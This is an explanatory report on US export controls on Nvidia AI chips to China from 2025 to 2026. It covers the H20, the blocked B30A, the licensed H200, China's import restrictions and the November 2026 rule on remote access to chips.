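Huang told investors on 28 May that Nvidia could not sell or repurpose the stock. Mobile World Live reported that the analyst Richard Windsor had also doubted that other markets would want such a slow chip. They were largely right, although Nvidia benefited by $180 million from selling some H20s outside China in the next quarter, according to Fortune (2025).

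Huang also ruled out another redesign. "We cannot reduce (the H20 chip) further to comply," he said, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia Takes $4.5B Inventory Charge Due to Chip Trade Policy*. Nvidia could presumably have used slower memory, but fast memory was the main reason to buy an H20.

### The reversal and the 15 percent share

In mid-July the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher (2025) reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the reversal was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted. He also argued that selling China a lesser chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Neither reason addressed the supercomputer risk the government had cited in April.

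The government began reviewing licence applications in late July and granted some in August. That month the administration announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales, in an arrangement that also covered AMD. President Trump said he had asked for 20 percent in return for his approval and settled for 15. He also called the H20 obsolete.

The government never turned the 15 percent request into a regulation. On its August call with investors, transcribed by AlphaStreet, Nvidia described the 15 percent as an "expectation" that officials had expressed. It warned in a filing that such a request could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors without such an arrangement, Fortune reported. The legal risk was real because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

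### Beijing's response and the collapse of sales

On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington's reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely, according to CTV News. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to control them remotely. Under Chinese law, a summons is not usually a penalty in itself, as Geopolitechs explained in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

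The worry about tracking had some basis in American proposals. In April, for instance, IFP had urged Washington to reward chipmakers for adding location checks, which would show roughly which country a chip was in. But this proposal was for future exports and was not evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia had not yet shipped any chips under its new licences when it spoke to investors at the end of that month. It left the H20 out of its forecast but thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if the political problems eased.

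By November, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, the price of roughly 4,000 chips by IFP's figure. A 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million. Nvidia's revenue from all products sold to companies based in China fell from $8.14 billion in the quarter to October of the previous year to $2.97 billion in the same quarter this year.

Kress told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Competition is unlikely to be the main reason, and pressure from Beijing better explains such a sudden drop in orders. Chinese companies had been ordering hundreds of thousands of H20s that spring, and IFP judged at the time that no Chinese chip could match it for inference. Huawei's best chip, the 910C,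 reportedly had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and Huawei could make only a limited number.

Sales did not recover. Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China in the quarter to April 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). By November, it had stopped selling AI chips there despite US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

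## The B30A proposal and the licensed H200

When H20 sales stalled in the summer of 2025, Nvidia was already working on a successor, the B30A, from its newer Blackwell generation. The US government blocked its sale to China that November. A month later it agreed to license the H200, an older chip whose performance had not been reduced for export. The Chinese government then held back most of the H200s, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

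### Half a B300

On 11 August 2025, President Trump said he might make a deal with China for a Blackwell chip if Nvidia took "30% to 50% off of it". The next week, Reuters' *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025) first described the B30A. Nvidia's flagship, the B300, joins two large dies, while the B30A would have one die and about half the computing speed. It would keep NVLink and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor. Huang said it was "too soon to know" whether the US government would allow a successor to the H20, according to Fortune (2025).

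The B30A's specifications were never final. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) gives the best public estimates of its computing power, memory bandwidth and price. The memory size comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China*.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 96 | $10,000–13,000 |
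| B30A | about 30,000 | about 4.0 | up to 144 | about $22,500 |
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 8.0 | 288 | about $53,000 |

The B300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The B30A would have half that, 30,000, which is more than 12 times the H20's score. This somewhat overstates the B30A's advantage, because its score is for 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips such as the H20 can't do. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), developers still mostly used 8 bits, at which the B300 is a third as fast. At 8 bits the B30A would score about 20,000, a little over eight times the H20's score.

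The B30A would read its memory no faster than the H20, so it would have little advantage in generating text for a few users at a time. Its main advantage would be in training and in serving large batches of requests.

Unlike Nvidia's earlier chips for China, the B30A far exceeded the limits in force when Nvidia designed it. According to Epoch AI, a single die can't be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so the B30A has a performance density of at least 35, compared with a limit of 5.92 for chips above 1,600 TPP. Nvidia would need a government exception to sell it.

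Halving a chip's speed is also a weak restriction if its price falls by more than half, because a buyer can install twice as many. IFP estimates that, compared with a B300 cluster of the same total computing power, a B30A cluster would need 1.1 times the spending on servers, twice as much on networking and 0.8 times as much on energy. Weighting these by their shares of a typical cluster's cost (71, 19 and 10 percent) gives a total cost 24 percent higher. IFP rounds this to 20 percent and thinks the Chinese government could easily cover it.

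Nvidia prepared one Blackwell product that stayed within the limits, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Asianet Newsable. Jon Peddie Research describes it as a cut-down graphics card for inference and visualisation. By October 2025, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of both this card and the H20.

### The refusal

Trump hinted that he might discuss Blackwell chips with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at their summit in South Korea in late October 2025, but afterwards said the subject had not come up. A few days later he said that the most advanced chips were for American companies. On 4 November his spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, said that Blackwell was "not something we're interested in selling to China at this time", as quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia cannot sell its most advanced AI chip to China*.

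That left some doubt about whether a reduced version counted. On 6 November The Information reported that the White House had told other federal agencies it would not permit the B30A either. By then several Chinese customers had samples, and Nvidia was changing the design, hoping the administration would reconsider, according to Business Recorder (2025).

The administration doesn't seem to have approved any reduced Blackwell chip since. All the licensed AI chip sales to China that Nvidia reported in November 2026 were of Hopper products.

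### The case for selling

Nvidia's most obvious interest is revenue. China provided about 13 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to Jon Peddie Research, down from about twice that share before the controls. In its most cautious scenario for B30A exports, IFP assumed that China would buy 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output for 2026. That works out at about 2.3 million B30As, worth some $51 billion at the reported price. Analysts expected Nvidia's total revenue to be $207 billion in the year to January 2026.

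The administration's own argument for sales, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made for the H20, was that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers who write programs for Nvidia chips find it hard to switch, but if they can't buy those chips, they have a reason to improve Huawei's software instead. Huang went further and warned that refusing the B30A could let China pull ahead in AI, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. IFP, which opposed the sales, agrees that Nvidia has an advantage to protect, and reports that Huawei's software malfunctions often and that developers have trained Chinese models overwhelmingly on American chips. The dependence argument supports selling some chips, but it doesn't establish how many or how good they need to be.

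The third argument is that sales would slow Huawei by taking its customers. This depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and the estimates differ a lot. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies HBM as the bottleneck. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Huawei was drawing on a stockpile of 2.9 million dies that TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, had made in Taiwan despite the export controls. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months.

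In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire attributes to the same firm a much lower figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, because of the memory shortage. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis figure for output equal to 146,000 B300s, or about 730,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which is closer to The Decoder's number.

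Even high production estimates leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. He considered this very aggressive, although the 2025 figure is almost exactly the SemiAnalysis projection in The Decoder. He calculated that Huawei would produce about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, falling to 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Huawei's plans include no chip better than the H200 before the end of 2027, and its two new chips for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C.

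In the short run, Nvidia's sales would hardly displace Huawei's, since Chinese companies would want everything both could supply. The argument that Nvidia's sales would hold Huawei back is harder to dismiss over a longer period, because a company with guaranteed customers can invest in expansion. IFP replies that Beijing will guarantee Huawei customers anyway, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. IFP would rather slow Huawei by restricting the machines and memory China needs to make AI chips.

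### The case against selling

Opponents mostly argue from total computing power. IFP expected American companies to produce AI chips equal to 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies to produce the equivalent of 167,000. If three quarters of the American chips went to buyers in the United States and none to China, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. The rest of the estimates follow from how many chips China buys:

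| Scenario for 2026 | New US computing power relative to China's |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times |
| No exports, but China smuggles in 4 percent of US chips | about 12 times |
| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 4 times |
| China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times |
| Every US chipmaker sells to China, which takes 45 percent, and supply is fixed | 0.9 times |

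IFP's headline comparison is a fall from 31 times to less than 4. But IFP gets the 31 by assuming perfect enforcement, while its actual estimate is based on about 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024. A fall from 12 to 4 is a fairer measure of what the B30A would have changed. That difference is still large, and it would affect research as well as finished models, since AI companies use most of their chips for experiments.

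IFP adds that chips for China could reduce supply elsewhere, because the B30A needs the same memory, packaging and manufacturing lines as the B300, and these may be the bottleneck.

BIS has warned that advanced AI could help an adversary develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Nvidia told Reuters that it designs its products "solely for beneficial commercial use", but it has no control over what buyers do with them. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power the Chinese military needs or whether it is short of it. A small number of chips might be enough for many military uses, in which case limiting the total wouldn't help much.

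### From cut-down chips to the H200

On 8 December 2025, the administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Trump's decision followed his summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). McGuire thinks fear of competition from Huawei was part of the reason.

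The change may have had more to do with politics than with the chips' performance, because Trump had promised to keep Blackwell in the United States and the H200 was a generation older. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, almost seven times the H20's and nearly ten times the limit of 1,600. Its TPP is about half the B30A's, but its 8-bit performance is closer to 80 percent of the B30A's, and it reads its memory 20 percent faster. IFP estimated that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 percent more than an equally powerful one of B300s. The B30A would have been a better deal for Chinese buyers, but not by a wide margin.

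Nvidia also no longer had any reason to reduce its chips' performance, because the government was deciding sale by sale and there was no threshold to stay under.

A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain AI chips, including the H200. The conditions in the Federal Register mainly concern quantity and use:

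- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- Production for China may not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The recipient must screen its customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely. Separate controls on military users still apply.

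The cap on volume matters because much of the argument is about how many chips China would get. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the real question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million, and cited an IFP estimate that China would buy more than two million in a year if it could. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in a single year until at least 2028.

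TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the licensed chips pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter. The tariff gives the government a share of the proceeds, as the 15 percent arrangement for the H20 was meant to do. Because it falls on imports, it may also avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

### Approved, shipped and delivered

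The US government approved the sale of almost 580,000 H200s to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Those chips would have the same combined TPP as about 153,000 B300s, nearly as much as IFP expected all Chinese chipmakers to produce in 2026.

Although the US approved H200 sales to China, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In early November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each in the preceding months. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the stored chips already counted as exported even though the mainland buyers didn't have them.

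Nvidia's own sales figures are much closer to the number delivered. It reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. IFP put the price of an H200 at $40,000 to $55,000 in 2025, which would make that 44,000 to 60,000 chips, enough for four to six companies with 10,000 each. Even at $20,000 a chip it would be only 120,000. Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong must therefore be missing from that quarter's revenue. Nvidia may have sold them earlier in the year or not yet counted them as sold, or the report may be too high. (The stored chips also slightly outnumber the approved ones, but both figures are approximate.)

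On 17 November, Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Its forecast included no such sales. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent, but Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while so many were waiting in Hong Kong.

These events count against one prediction by opponents of the sales. McGuire had called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, and IFP had expected the Chinese restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink. When offered a chip almost seven times as powerful as the H20, Beijing restricted that too. But it let some through, so it may be rationing imports to protect Huawei's sales while giving the largest companies enough chips to keep up.

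### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could rent an advanced chip from a Malaysian company without a licence, but it needed one to buy the same chip for its own data centre in Malaysia. BIS confirmed the licence requirement for such purchases in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig.

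A rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule defines "significant" as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 have a combined TPP of 2.7 times that threshold.

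Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so operators can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, which probably account for much of ByteDance's chip use.

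The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporters file reports. These reports must be monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

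ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story from 16 November, says the rule took effect immediately. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, which was on 19 November. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from then, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

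Unusually, BIS did not write its own rule, which its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to that scandal. Huang's departure removed the most prominent advocate of selling to China.

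Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. He was leaving that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time in 2026.

Congress had been working on tighter controls. By mid-November the House had passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences to export advanced chips to China, have the Commerce Department track where chips end up, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment.
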